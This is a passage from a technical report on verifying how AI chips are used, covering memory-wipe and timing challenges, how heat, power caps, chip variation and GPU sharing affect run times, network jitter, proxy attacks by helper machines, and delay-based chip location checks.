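The only complete wipe in the analysis was on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, where the program erased more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and all of an attached drive. Some memory can never be erased because it holds the operating system and drivers. samdorey expects this to be less than 1 GiB on a large system. The prover also has to wipe every device at the same time, or it could move the data from one to another. The analysis leaves open how to include the network switches, which also have memory.

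### The memory that the declared job loses

A memory challenge works only to the extent that it fills the space where hidden data could be stored, and the declared computation can't use that space either. On an H100 with 80 GB, a block of 60 GB leaves 20 GB for everything else. The model with 70 billion weights from the earlier example needs 70 GB at 8 bits per weight, so it could not run during the challenge.

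Smaller models would fit, but could serve far fewer users. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits takes up 16 GB and normally leaves 64 GB for the key-value caches of its conversations. The challenge would leave only 4 GB, enough for a sixteenth of the conversations. Since a GPU produces far more text in large batches than in small ones, the operator would lose most of its output. Monfared and colleagues found that the residency test had a negligible effect on power draw and throughput, but this can hold only for a declared job that never needed the reserved memory. They also note that a prover running a large model has to give up much of its speed to pass the test, which they treat as a deterrent. An honest prover that declared a large model would lose just as much speed.

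The verifier could limit the challenge to the memory the declared job leaves free. But for a service, this amount changes from second to second as conversations begin and end. The prover would have to reserve space for its busiest moment, and could use that space for undeclared work the rest of the time. Using the declared weights as the challenge data would take no extra memory, because they have to be in HBM anyway, but it would provide no evidence about the rest of the chip.

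A wipe occupies all of the memory for a limited time instead of part of it permanently. A daily wipe that left out the disks would take 43 minutes, or 3 per cent of the machine's time, plus the time to reload the declared model. A weekly wipe that included 24 hours for the disks would use 14 per cent. Between wipes, the prover could fill the memory with anything.

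## Heat, power limits, chip variation and shared use

All the tests described so far compare a run time with a reference, but honest run times sometimes vary by much more than the delay a test is meant to detect. SAGE's time limit was less than 0.5 per cent above the average honest run time. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100 lowered its clock from 1,980 to 1,815 megahertz because a quantum computer simulation had reached the GPU's power limit. Work whose speed is proportional to clock speed takes 9 per cent longer at the lower setting, an increase almost twenty times SAGE's margin.

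The verifier needs to know how long each cause of variation lasts, because repeated tests average out random noise but not a constant offset. If a chip is always 4 per cent slower than its neighbour, repeating the test only measures that difference more precisely.

### Power limits

A chip's power consumption is roughly

*P* ≈ *a* × *C* × *V*<sup>2</sup> × *f* + *V* × *I*<sub>leak</sub>

Here *f* is the clock frequency, *V* is the voltage, *C* is the electrical capacitance of the circuits, and *a* is the share of them that switch in each cycle. *I*<sub>leak</sub> is the leakage current, which flows through transistors even when they are switched off. When a GPU approaches its power limit, it lowers its clock frequency. A slower clock needs less voltage, so the GPU also lowers the voltage, and power falls faster than speed. If voltage fell in proportion to frequency and nothing leaked, speed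 would be proportional to the cube root of power, and cutting power by a third would reduce speed by about 13 per cent.

The operator can also set a lower limit, called a power cap, to save electricity. In *Green500*, Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on Kuma, a cluster of H100s at the Swiss university EPFL. They ran Linpack, a standard benchmark that solves a large system of equations, on 320 GPUs at once.

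| Year | Power limit per GPU | Speed (thousand trillion operations per second) | Run time compared with 700 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 700 W | 11.95 | – |
| 2024 | 500 W | 11.66 | +2.5% |
| 2024 | 350 W | 8.85 | +35% |
| 2025 | 700 W | 12.31 | – |
| 2025 | 450 W | 10.99 | +12% |

The 2024 figures probably understate the effect of the 500-watt cap. Richart and colleagues later found that some of the GPUs had faulty cooling, which would have slowed the 700-watt run the most.

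A dishonest operator could also declare a false power cap to justify longer run times. If the operator declares a cap of 450 watts but leaves its GPUs at 700, it finishes each job in 89 per cent of the expected time and has the other 11 per cent free for other work. A power meter could expose this, since Kuma drew 292 kilowatts at the 700-watt setting and 207 at the 450-watt setting, but the verifier would need to install the meter on the operator's premises.

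#### Which jobs reach the limit

Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, tested 16 H100s and 16 H200s with power caps from 200 to 700 watts, running each program 50 times per GPU at every setting. Multiplying large matrices always used all the power available, and its speed fluctuated noticeably under a fixed cap. Between 500 and 700 watts, each additional 100 watts made it about 10 per cent faster. A program that only streams data from memory kept its full speed on the H100 even at 200 watts, but slowed at 300 watts and below on the H200, whose faster memory needs more power.

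Newer chips show a similar contrast between programs. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, found that NVIDIA's B300 used 95 to 97 per cent of its 1,100 watts on one image-recognition model, but only 36 to 53 per cent on models of an older design.

Memory-bound jobs, such as generating text for a single user, therefore have the steadiest run times. Compute-bound tests are better at exposing hidden training, but power limits disturb their run times.

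A GPU's power draw also depends on the numbers in the calculation. Random data makes more transistors switch than constant data does, and Ujeniya and colleagues found that this alone could change the power draw by up to 100 watts. The verifier should therefore measure its reference on the kind of data it will send. If it measured the reference with matrices of zeros and then sent random ones, honest answers could look late.

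### Heat

A GPU turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and the heat slows it in two ways. Hot transistors leak more current, so a GPU at its power limit has less power left for calculation and has to lower its clock speed. If the chip gets hotter still, it cuts its voltage and frequency to protect itself. *ETCInfer* (2026), a proposal for managing heat in AI data centres, describes this second effect, called thermal throttling.

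A GPU takes a minute or two to warm up. In *GreenDynaMix* (2026), a study of heat and ageing in GPUs, a desktop RTX 4090 running small language models warmed from idle to a plateau of 70 to 75°C within a 160-second recording. The same GPU levelled off near 50°C when running a video game, so the final temperature depends on the job.

Richart and colleagues ran Linpack 40 times in a row on each Kuma server. Healthy servers sustained about 189 trillion operations per second, but several others slowed markedly after two or three runs. At the healthy speed, a run of the size they give for a single server takes about 36 seconds by Linpack's usual operation count, so the slowdown appeared only after a minute or more of heavy work. The manufacturer traced it to defective thermal pads, which should carry heat away from the chip. Replacing them restored the affected servers to normal speed, though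 one server developed problems during the second round of tests.

A half-second test on a cool GPU would probably have missed this fault, but a long declared job on the same GPU would have looked suspiciously slow. The verifier can also make the opposite error if it measures its reference time on a hot GPU, because a prover whose GPU is cool when the challenge arrives can then finish early and use the spare time.

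#### Position in the server

In a typical air-cooled server, fans push air from front to back, so the GPUs at the rear get air that the front ones have already warmed. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) reports on four such servers, each with eight H200s. Throughout each training run, the rear GPUs were hotter than the front ones, by up to 27 per cent, and lowered their clocks more often. The study gives each GPU's slowdown only relative to the others, so it does not provide an allowance that a verifier could use. In servers with AMD's MI250, which has two processors in each package, even processors in the same package differed by 5 to 10°C.

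These differences grow when several GPUs work on one model, because they have to wait for each other whenever they exchange results. *Lit Silicon* (2025) examined an AMD server in which the hottest GPUs ran at the lowest clock speeds, and the gap between slow and fast GPUs grew from one layer of the model to the next.

Water cooling largely removes the effect of temperature on speed. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 304 air-cooled A100s and 384 water-cooled H100s at a German computing centre over several months, with runs of at least ten minutes. Hotter A100s were slower. The H100s stayed within about 2 degrees of 53°C, and their temperature was unrelated to their speed. But they still reached their power limit and lowered their clocks, so water cooling does not make compute-bound run times constant.

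### Differences between chips of the same model

Chips with the same name and specifications differ because manufacturing is not perfectly uniform. Some leak more current than others or need a higher voltage to run at the same frequency, so they settle at a lower clock speed under the same power limit.

*Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of these differences. It covers more than 90 per cent of the GPUs in five American clusters, the biggest of which had 27,648, and includes 18,800 hours of data. Excluding outliers, the time for the same matrix multiplication varied by 7 to 9 per cent within a cluster. Some outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU.

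Two other programs, both memory-bound, varied by only about 1 per cent. Training an image-recognition network varied by 14 per cent on single GPUs and by 22 per cent on groups of four, where the slowest GPU held up the rest.

The slow GPUs tended to stay slow. On one air-cooled cluster, eight of the ten slowest at matrix multiplication were also outliers at training the image network. The variation was similar across days of the week and times of day, so changes in the building's cooling were probably not the main cause. Run time on that cluster correlated closely with clock frequency (–0.97) and much less with temperature (0.46). GPUs at the same temperature could differ by 10 per cent.

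These were older chips, mostly NVIDIA's V100 from 2017. In *ClusterBench*, Ujeniya and colleagues found a spread of less than 5 per cent for matrix multiplication on A100s, and less than 0.05 per cent for streaming data from memory on the A100, H100 and H200. The 5 per cent figure covers only the middle nine-tenths of the measurements, so the newer chips may not be more uniform than the older ones.

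Ujeniya and colleagues also report that the performance of a single component varies by less than 1 per cent over time, but the individual components they plot are CPUs. In their study of power caps, they report only that a single GPU varies by less than 5 per cent. One of the 16 H200s in that study consistently used about 10 per cent more power for its memory than the others. Memory and processors share one power limit, so this GPU has less power left for arithmetic, which can make it consistently slower.

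Chips of the same model can differ in how quickly they change clock frequency. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) found such differences among four A100s in the same server. These differences could affect short tests that begin on an idle GPU.

Chip variation gives a prover slack if the verifier uses one time limit for all chips of the same model. The limit has to be loose enough for the slowest honest chip, so every faster chip has time to spare. If chip speeds were spread evenly over a range of 5 per cent, the average chip would have about 2.5 per cent of its time free. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, this would add up to the capacity of about 250 GPUs.

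### Small variations in memory and scheduling

Several other causes delay individual operations by tiny amounts. Memory cells lose their charge and need rewriting every few tens of milliseconds, and a read that arrives during this refresh has to wait. Error-correction circuits may take extra time to repair a faulty bit. Cache contents depend on what ran before, and the GPU does not always assign work to its multiprocessors in the same order.

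None of these studies measures refresh or error correction separately, but the memory-streaming test varied by less than 0.05 per cent in runs of ten minutes or more, which limits how much either can matter over a long run. Shorter tests vary more. SAGE's half-second runs had a standard deviation of 0.18 per cent, which also includes the effect of any small changes in clock speed.

Delays from refresh and scheduling are close to random, so they average out more as a test gets longer. Temperature changes too slowly to average out in this way. Ten short tests in quick succession all run at nearly the same temperature, so they are not ten independent measurements. A low power cap, a badly cooled position or a slow chip affects every test in the same direction, so its effect does not average out at all.

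### Sharing a GPU with other work

Many programs cannot keep a modern GPU busy, so operators often let several programs share one. Schieffer and colleagues ran seven copies of various scientific and AI programs together on an H100 and compared this with running them one after another on the whole GPU. Sharing increased total output 1.4-fold on average, and about 2.5-fold for the two programs that used the GPU least efficiently. NVIDIA's GPUs offer three main ways to share.

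| Method | What each program gets | What the programs still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | The whole GPU for a short, fixed turn | All of the GPU's hardware, in turn |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | A set percentage of the multiprocessors | Memory capacity and bandwidth, the second-level cache, power |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Its own multiprocessors, memory and part of the second-level cache | Power, cooling, the link to the host, part of the address-translation hardware |

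With time-slicing, two programs that always have work waiting each take at least twice as long as they would alone. The GPU also does no calculation while it switches between them. With MPS, the programs run side by side, but they can slow each other by competing for memory bandwidth or pushing each other's data out of the cache. A fatal error in one program stops the others, so Schieffer and colleagues consider MPS unsuitable for sharing a GPU between different users.

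MIG separates programs most strictly. On the H100 that Schieffer and colleagues used, the smallest partition has 16 of the GPU's 132 multiprocessors and about an eighth of its memory. The GPU can hold seven such partitions, which leaves 20 multiprocessors unusable.

But MIG doesn't divide the power supply. When one copy of a small language model trained alone on the whole GPU, it used 500 to 650 watts and the clock speed stayed high. Seven copies in separate partitions together exceeded the 700-watt limit, and the GPU repeatedly lowered its clock speed. A program in one partition can therefore slow down because of programs in the others, even though it has its own processors and memory.

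The partitions also share the PCIe link to the host and a cache of recent memory address translations, according to *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025). Outside the GPU, programs can compete for the same PCIe switch, host memory and disk. *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters* (2025) proposes a controller that moves programs between partitions to avoid this.

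Evidence for the newest chips is weaker. *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports results consistent with interference, but it tested a substitute for MIG because its authors could not switch MIG on in their environment.

#### Lawful neighbours and hidden work

A neighbouring job slows the declared job by taking time, bandwidth or power from it. Another customer's lawful job causes the same slowdown as a hidden training run that uses the same resources, so timing alone cannot distinguish them. Monfared and colleagues measured delays when language models ran alongside, and those delays would have been the same whether or not the models had been declared.

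Checking only one job is not enough, because with MIG a declared job can finish on time in one partition while six undeclared jobs run in the others. The prover could declare every job on the GPU, but the verifier would then have to check each one, and a cloud provider may not know exactly what its customers run.

The verifier can at least test how much of a GPU the declared job has. Schieffer and colleagues counted the multiprocessors in each MIG partition by timing alone:

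1. They started one group of threads that fills a whole multiprocessor for a known time.
2. They ran the test again with two groups, then three, and so on. As long as each group had its own multiprocessor, all of them finished together and the total time stayed the same.
3. With one group more than the number of multiprocessors, the extra group had to wait for a free one, and the total time doubled.

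Run time doubles at 17 groups on the smallest partition and at 133 on the whole H100. The count matched NVIDIA's software in every case. A lower clock makes every run longer but does not change the number of groups at which the time doubles, so a remote verifier could use the same method to distinguish a small partition from a whole GPU slowed by heat. The verifier would have to make each group's work last much longer than the network delay and require an answer that depends on the work. A prover could still merge the partitions before the test, but it would first have to stop the hidden jobs in them.

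### Remedies at the machine

A verifier can reduce most of these variations, but several of the remedies depend on settings or readings that the prover controls.

| Remedy | What it reduces | Main cost | What the prover controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed clock | Changes of speed from heat and power limits | A slower GPU | The clock setting |
| Warm-up period | Differences between a cold and a hot GPU | Several minutes per test | Little, if the warm-up consists of challenges |
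| Exclusive use | Delays from other programs | Interrupted work for other users | Which programs it stops |
| Temperature and clock readings | Uncertainty about why a run was late | Very little | The readings |
| A baseline for each chip | Lasting differences between chips | Supervised testing of every chip | The conditions of the test, if it takes place on the prover's premises |

In every form of cheating in this table, the prover gains by making the verifier believe that the GPU is slower, hotter or busier with lawful work than it really is.

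#### Fixed clocks

*ETCInfer* notes that operators can set the clocks, voltages and power caps of NVIDIA GPUs through NVIDIA's management software. Fixing the clock makes run times steadier only if the clock is low enough that the GPU never reaches its power limit. This may explain why Sinha and colleagues saw no improvement when they fixed the settings of 12 V100s. The variation stayed at about 9 per cent with the normal limit of 300 watts, and doubled to 18 per cent when they reduced the limit to 150 watts.

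The H100s in the power-cap study have a base frequency of 1,665 megahertz and a maximum of 1,980. Fixing them at the base frequency makes compute-bound work take up to 19 per cent longer. If the prover declares this setting but secretly runs at the maximum, it gains up to 16 per cent of the GPU's time for other work. The operator of a current GPU can change the clock setting at will. A way to lock the clock from outside, which Doku and Dinda wish for, would solve this problem.

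#### Warm-up

*Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) describes the common practice of discarding the first 10 runs and averaging the next 100. The discarded runs fill the caches and get past the software's start-up work, but ten short runs may not bring the GPU to a steady temperature. Ten-minute runs, as in *ClusterBench*, are safer.

The verifier can warm up the GPU itself, without trusting the prover to do it, by sending challenges continuously for ten minutes and judging only the last few. The GPU does no declared work during the test, so one test per hour would use a sixth of its time.

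#### Exclusive use

If the declared job runs alone on the GPU during a test, other permitted programs cannot slow it down. But the prover learns from a request for exclusive use that a test is coming, and can pause undeclared work along with everything else. The test then measures the GPU's speed when nothing else is running, which is useful as a baseline but is no evidence of what runs at other times.

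A permanent ban on sharing would avoid the warning, but an operator running programs like those that Schieffer and colleagues tested would lose nearly 30 per cent of its output on average. An operator running a large language model that fills its GPUs would lose much less.

#### Temperature and clock readings

A lower clock speed can fully explain a late answer, so clock readings would be very useful if the verifier could trust them. But the prover controls the host that supplies the readings and can forge them, as it can the performance counters. A prover that spends a fifth of its time on hidden work could report a clock speed a fifth lower.

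In *ClusterBench*, Ujeniya and colleagues compared two CPU servers. Each ran faster when its clock was higher, but in the combined data a higher clock appeared to go with lower performance. A verifier that fitted a single correction to even honest readings from many chips could therefore adjust run times in the wrong direction, so it would need a separate correction for each chip.

#### A baseline for each chip

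A separate reference for every chip would remove most of the slack from chip variation. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) says that measuring thousands of GPUs takes a lot of time and labour, but needs to be done only once because the differences between GPUs last. *PAL* (2024), which presents a method for assigning jobs in clusters whose GPUs vary in speed, also reports that slow GPUs are consistently slow.

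Repairs and software updates can still make a baseline out of date. The Kuma servers became faster when the manufacturer replaced their thermal pads, and a verifier still using the old baseline would have given the operator extra slack. Software can make a bigger difference than any of this. Zand and colleagues found that two B300 servers with identical chips differed by a factor of 2.1 in the time to the first token of a reply, only because one used a development version of the model-serving program.

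The verifier would therefore have to repeat the measurements regularly. In *ClusterBench*, Ujeniya and colleagues tested their clusters every two weeks. A ten-minute test at that interval takes up only 0.05 per cent of a GPU's time.

Supervising the measurements is harder. A prover that lowers the power cap only while the verifier records the baseline will have spare time in every later test. The verifier could measure the chips before the prover receives them, but a chip later placed in the hot rear of a server may run slower than it did on the test bench, even if the prover is honest. The verifier also has to know which chip is running the test, or the prover could substitute a fast chip for a slow one. None of the fingerprints described earlier has been shown to tell apart two chips of the same model.

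## Timing over a network and help from another machine

In most of the experiments described so far, the clock was inside or next to the machine that did the work. An inspector in another country has to time the reply from the far end of a network, and therefore measures

*T*<sub>measured</sub> = *T*<sub>compute</sub> + *T*<sub>fixed</sub> + *T*<sub>queue</sub> + *T*<sub>added</sub>

The fixed delay, *T*<sub>fixed</sub>, is the time a message and its reply would need on an empty network. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a data centre 1,000 km away adds at least 10 milliseconds to each round trip. The queueing delay, *T*<sub>queue</sub>, is the time messages wait behind other traffic in switches and routers. It varies from one message to the next, and this variation is called jitter. *T*<sub>added</sub> is any delay the prover deliberately adds before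 answering.

Queueing can only lengthen a trip, so the verifier can estimate the fixed delay by sending many small messages that need no computation and taking the shortest round trip. But the prover answers these messages too. If it delays every reply by 20 milliseconds, the verifier will overestimate the fixed delay and set its time limit too high, giving the prover 20 extra milliseconds in every later challenge. A verifier that knows where the data centre is can limit this trick by comparing the shortest round trip with the time a signal takes to travel the cable and back.

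### Long tasks and short delays

Many kinds of cheating slow a computation by a certain percentage, so the delay grows with the length of the task, while jitter stays the same. If cheating lengthens the run by a fraction ε and the verifier has to allow for jitter *J*, the delay exceeds the jitter when

*T*<sub>compute</sub> > *J* / ε

With 30 milliseconds of network jitter, a slowdown of 1.7 per cent becomes detectable once the task takes longer than about 1.8 seconds. In a ten-minute task the same slowdown adds 10 seconds, so the jitter hardly matters. Variation in the chip's own speed then becomes the main problem, since a 1 per cent change in clock speed shifts the run time by 6 seconds.

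A longer task does not help if cheating adds only a single short delay. The most important example is a prover that forwards the challenge to another computer and passes on the answer. Forwarding may add 50 microseconds whether the task lasts a second or an hour.

### MITRE's test on an office network

In *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation* (2012), Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues at MITRE, an American research organisation, tested how well timing works over a real network. They adapted Pioneer's checksum method to ordinary office computers running Windows. Their program read its own code in 2.5 million rounds, which took about 111 milliseconds including the network delay. They kept the time near 100 milliseconds so that people using the computers would not notice the interruption.

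Thirty-one identical Dell desktops ran the program. A server sent each one a nonce every two seconds and timed the reply. The server reached the desktops over ten network links, through six switches and three routers.

In the attack, an altered program computed the checksum from a clean copy of the original and gave the server a false address for its own location. To make the checksum match this address, the altered program needed 14 instructions at the end of each block of code, where the honest program needed 5. This lengthened the run by 1.7 per cent on average, or about 1.9 milliseconds.

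Honest times varied much less than that. Kovah and colleagues took about 200 measurements per computer and set limits three standard deviations above and below the average. On 30 of the 31 computers, these limits were within 0.42 milliseconds of the average. On the remaining computer, they were 1.3 milliseconds from the average, which was still less than the attack's average delay. Kovah and colleagues conclude that the server could distinguish altered from honest programs over all ten links, but do not give a detection rate.

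They also checked whether a verifier could measure one computer and apply the resulting limits to the others. In the comparisons they report, up to 9 of 190 honest answers from one computer fell outside another's limits, but never more than two in a row, so an alarm that required three in a row would have produced no false alarms. That result is a little optimistic because they derived the rule from the same data.

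Most of the unusual times came from the computers rather than the network. Kovah and colleagues could tell because the desktops also timed the checksum with their own clocks, and most of the unusual times appeared in both sets of measurements. An early version of the program stopped the other processor cores during the check, but the Windows functions it used to do this added irregular delays of up to 16 milliseconds. Kovah and colleagues removed this step, which left the other cores free to run other code.

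Distance also affected the times. Moving two of the computers from one link away to three barely changed their times, but the times increased once the traffic crossed three routers. Kovah and colleagues suggest a single range for the whole site, with the lower limit from the nearest position and the upper limit from the farthest. This is convenient, but it gives a dishonest computer near the server some extra time before it exceeds the limit.

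The method worked in this test on a well-run local network. The test does not show that the method would work between countries, and the attacker was not the strongest possible. Kovah and colleagues built another attack that removes itself just before the check and returns soon afterwards, and their system did not detect it.

#### A clock on the motherboard

Kovah and colleagues expected that a test over a wide-area network would have to run prohibitively long to overcome the jitter, so they tried to avoid it by moving the clock to the computer under test. They wanted a check that an office worker would not notice. An operator could more easily spare a GPU for a few seconds.

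Kovah and colleagues timed the checksum with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on the motherboard. The TPM signs readings of its own counter that show how many ticks the checksum took, so the server can judge the run time regardless of network delay. They were the first to build this, though other researchers had proposed it.

In tests on 32 desktops, an attack was potentially detectable, but TPMs of the same model counted different numbers of ticks for the same work, so each computer needed its own baseline. One TPM had become much more erratic than in earlier experiments, perhaps from overuse. The whole check took 1.3 seconds, including over a second to read the counter twice.

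### Where to put the clock

A clock closer to the chip can resolve shorter delays. Timing over wireless connections is imprecise. Li, Hu and colleagues, in *Practical Analysis Framework for Software-based Attestation Scheme*, examined SCUBA, a timing scheme for wireless sensors in which the fastest network round trip took at most 22 milliseconds and the slowest took 51. On MITRE's wired network, the standard deviation was below 0.14 milliseconds on all but one computer, even including variation in the computation. On the bus inside a single computer, Li, McCune and Perrig (2011), in *VIPER*, measured a standard deviation of 4 nanoseconds, about 35,000 times smaller than 0.14 milliseconds.

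| Place of the clock | Delay between clock and chip | What the verifier has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant server | Usually milliseconds, varying with traffic | Nothing at the prover's end | Jitter hides short delays |
| TPM on the motherboard | No network delay, but over a second for two readings | The TPM's key and a baseline for each TPM | Coarse and slow |
| Trusted program on the host | About 500 nanoseconds over PCIe | The protected area of the host's CPU | The operator can attack the CPU physically |
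| Inspector's device in the rack | About 10 nanoseconds per metre of cable for a round trip, plus network cards and host software | The device and its seals | The operator has to admit the inspector |

The device in the rack is probably the best choice when an inspector faces a hostile operator and the test depends on short delays. It can also watch the server's other network connections during a test, which is impossible from abroad. A distant server is good enough to detect a large slowdown in a long computation.

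The verifier may have to be close to the machine it is checking. Amodo's proof of memory erasure fails if the verifier has to allow 1.6 milliseconds for a round trip instead of 1. Even without queueing, a round trip takes longer than 1.6 milliseconds if the verifier is more than 160 km away by fibre.

### When another machine computes the answer

In a proxy attack, the prover forwards the challenge to a second machine and returns that machine's answer as its own. The checksum is correct even though the declared chip did none of the work.

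Kovah and colleagues tested forwarding the challenge between two identical desktops on the same part of the network. This raised the average time from 109.9 to 111.5 milliseconds, an increase the server could detect. But when a slower laptop forwarded its challenge to one of the desktops, the laptop's time fell from 128.3 to 111.3 milliseconds. The desktop's speed more than made up for the forwarding delay, and the laptop could have held back the answer until the expected time. The TPM clock did no better, since forwarding between the two desktops changed its count only from 844.25 to 844.87 ticks.

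A helper that is *s* times as fast as the declared chip and takes time *H* to reach and return from finishes before an honest prover if

*H* < *T*<sub>compute</sub> × (1 − 1/*s*)

The right-hand side grows with the length of the task, so the long tasks that overcome jitter also make a fast helper more useful to a cheat.

#### VIPER's short challenges

VIPER takes the opposite approach and makes each challenge too short for the device to get help from another machine. Li, McCune and Perrig designed it to check the firmware of devices such as network cards and keyboards. The host's CPU acts as the verifier and times the responses over the computer's internal bus. A malicious network card is well placed to attempt a proxy attack because it already has a connection to the outside.

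They built the system for an old Netgear network card with two 200-megahertz processors. Three blocks of the checksum took the card about 827 nanoseconds. The shortest possible exchange with a helper consists of one minimum-sized message in each direction, and at the card's speed of 1 gigabit per second these take

2 × 72 × 8 / 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 1,152 nanoseconds

So even a helper that calculates infinitely fast would make the answer 325 nanoseconds late, and the bus's timing is regular enough for the CPU to detect this. The helper that Li, McCune and Perrig built was far slower. With a direct cable between the two computers and no time spent on calculation, the CPU received the answer after 43.7 microseconds, compared with 2.2 microseconds for an honest card.

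VIPER also makes the helper send more data. The CPU sends the next challenge before the card answers the current one, and the new challenge determines which of its 26 checksum values the card must return. The helper cannot predict which value that will be, so it has to send back every value that may have changed. Other devices in the same computer could also help, so the CPU checks the fastest ones first and keeps them busy while it checks the rest.

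A single short challenge covers too little memory, so the CPU has to send hundreds in succession. To keep the CPU and the card synchronised, Li, McCune and Perrig had to double the work per challenge to six blocks. Six blocks take longer than 1,152 nanoseconds, so the synchronised version is safe against the helper they built but not against the fastest possible helper.

Li, Hu and colleagues also object that three blocks leave at least 23 of the processor's registers free, while a cheat may need only one or two. A shorter challenge can generally occupy less of the chip.

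#### The condition for excluding a helper

Li, Hu and colleagues also give a general rule for when timing can exclude a helper. The time limit has to be long enough for an honest prover on a slow network trip, but too short for a cheat whose messages all travel quickly. If *J* is now the difference between the slowest and fastest round trips from verifier to prover, and *H* is the helper's shortest round trip, the rule is

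*T*<sub>compute</sub> + *J* < *H*

SCUBA cannot meet this condition over its wireless network, because *J* is at least 29 milliseconds and *H* is at most 22. No time limit would work, however short the computation. An inspector checking a data centre from far away has the same problem, because the helper may be in the next rack, where *H* is only microseconds, while jitter on a long connection can easily reach milliseconds. To rule out a nearby helper, the inspector needs a clock close to the chip.

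#### SAGE's margin

SAGE has such a clock in a protected program on the GPU's own host. Ivanov and colleagues argue in their preprint that sending the challenge to a GPU in another computer would add the network's delay to the measured time. The verifier could therefore detect the other GPU by choosing so few rounds that the time limit is shorter than the network delay.

Their tested program does not meet this condition. Its time limit was 496 milliseconds, whereas a round trip through 20,000 km of fibre, halfway round the Earth, takes about 200. Even if the helper is no faster than the declared GPU, the added delay has to exceed the margin between the average honest run and the limit:

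0.4964 − 0.4941 seconds = 2.3 milliseconds

VIPER's helper needed less than 0.044 milliseconds, and the forwarding in MITRE's test took about 1.5 milliseconds. With either delay, an identical GPU in the same data centre would usually answer in time. Counting only travel time, an identical GPU could be up to 230 km away. A GPU that was 10 per cent faster would save another 45 milliseconds and could be more than 4,000 km away.

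Ivanov and colleagues add that frequent challenges would amplify the effect. But a delay of 0.044 milliseconds is 0.009 per cent of the run, so a tiny change in the GPU's clock speed would hide it.

If a helper were as quick to reach as VIPER's, a verifier following the advice of Ivanov and colleagues would have to limit each challenge to about eight rounds of the checksum loop instead of 100,000. Starting the program and adding up the results of more than 200,000 threads would probably take up much of that time. Ivanov and colleagues did not test challenges that short.

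They also assume that in a server with several identical GPUs, it does not matter which one runs the checksum, since none is faster than the others. This may be acceptable to a customer who wants an untampered computation, but it is a serious problem for an inspector, because a GPU that runs the checksum in place of another leaves the other free for undeclared work.

### Which chip answered

A correct and timely answer is therefore evidence that the prover had access to some hardware at least as fast as the declared hardware. Similarly, *Lightweight Remote Attestation using Physical Functions* (Schulz, Wachsmann and Sadeghi, 2011) notes that tests relying on a processor's peculiarities, such as its caches, tie a computation to a type of device and not to an individual one.

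Help from another machine matters most when a verifier checks many chips in turn. If each GPU in a cluster receives one half-second challenge per hour, each at a different time, a single spare GPU could answer for several thousand of them. The verifier can prevent this by challenging all the declared GPUs at once. The prover then needs as many suitable GPUs as it declared, though the verifier still does not know whether they are the ones it declared.

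A signature from the key inside each GPU would not solve the problem by itself, because a GPU can sign an answer that another one has computed. Schulz and colleagues propose to tie every step of the checksum to the chip. They use a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences from manufacturing, so that no two copies behave alike. It works as follows:

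1. The processor gives the circuit the current value of the checksum.
2. The circuit returns a number that only this chip can produce.
3. That number helps to determine which memory location the checksum reads next.

A helper would need a new number from the original chip at every step. With 100,000 steps and 44 microseconds per exchange, the exchanges would add 4.4 seconds to a half-second test. The delay now grows with the length of the task, so the verifier can use a long task again.

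But the verifier also has to know the right numbers. The manufacturer could give it a secret mathematical model of each circuit, but Schulz and colleagues say the security of circuits that allow this needs more study. Alternatively, the verifier could record complete challenges and answers before the chip leaves a safe place, but it would eventually run out of unused ones, and any software change would make the recorded answers useless. For AI chips, the manufacturer would have to build in a suitable circuit with a fast connection to the arithmetic units.

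An inspector's device could detect some help from other machines without requiring new chips. Kovah and colleagues point out that a computer fully occupied by a test should not be communicating with other machines, so any such traffic during the test is suspicious. The device would have to watch every connection, including the fast links between GPUs.

### Using delay to locate a chip

The same travel time that complicates a computing test can show where a chip is. If a reply arrives after a round trip of time *t*, and signals travel at speed *v*, the responder is at most

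*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

away. In fibre, a round trip of 1 millisecond puts the responder within 100 km. A cautious verifier would allow 150 km, because radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

The prover can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but it cannot make the chip seem closer. A short delay is therefore good evidence that the chip is near a certain place, but a long delay is poor evidence that it is far from that place. Any time the chip spends preparing its reply also adds to the apparent distance, at 100 km per millisecond.

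Governments are interested in verifying where chips are because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved them through other countries. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite positioning is a poor solution because its signals can be faked and often don't reach the inside of a data centre. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers delay-based schemes the most promising.

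In these schemes, servers at known places, called landmarks, send messages to the chip and time its signed replies. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, developers have already demonstrated this with NVIDIA's H100. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia and a landmark in Singapore receives its reply 10 milliseconds after sending a message, the chip is within 1,000 km by fibre, which rules out mainland China. A few milliseconds of jitter would ruin a precise timing test of a computation, but here it adds only a few hundred kilometres to that limit.

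NVIDIA has developed software of this kind. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* describes an optional update that uses the GPU's confidential computing features and the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. When the article was published, NVIDIA had demonstrated the software privately but not released it. A smuggler would presumably not install an optional update, but a missing reply could prompt an investigation.

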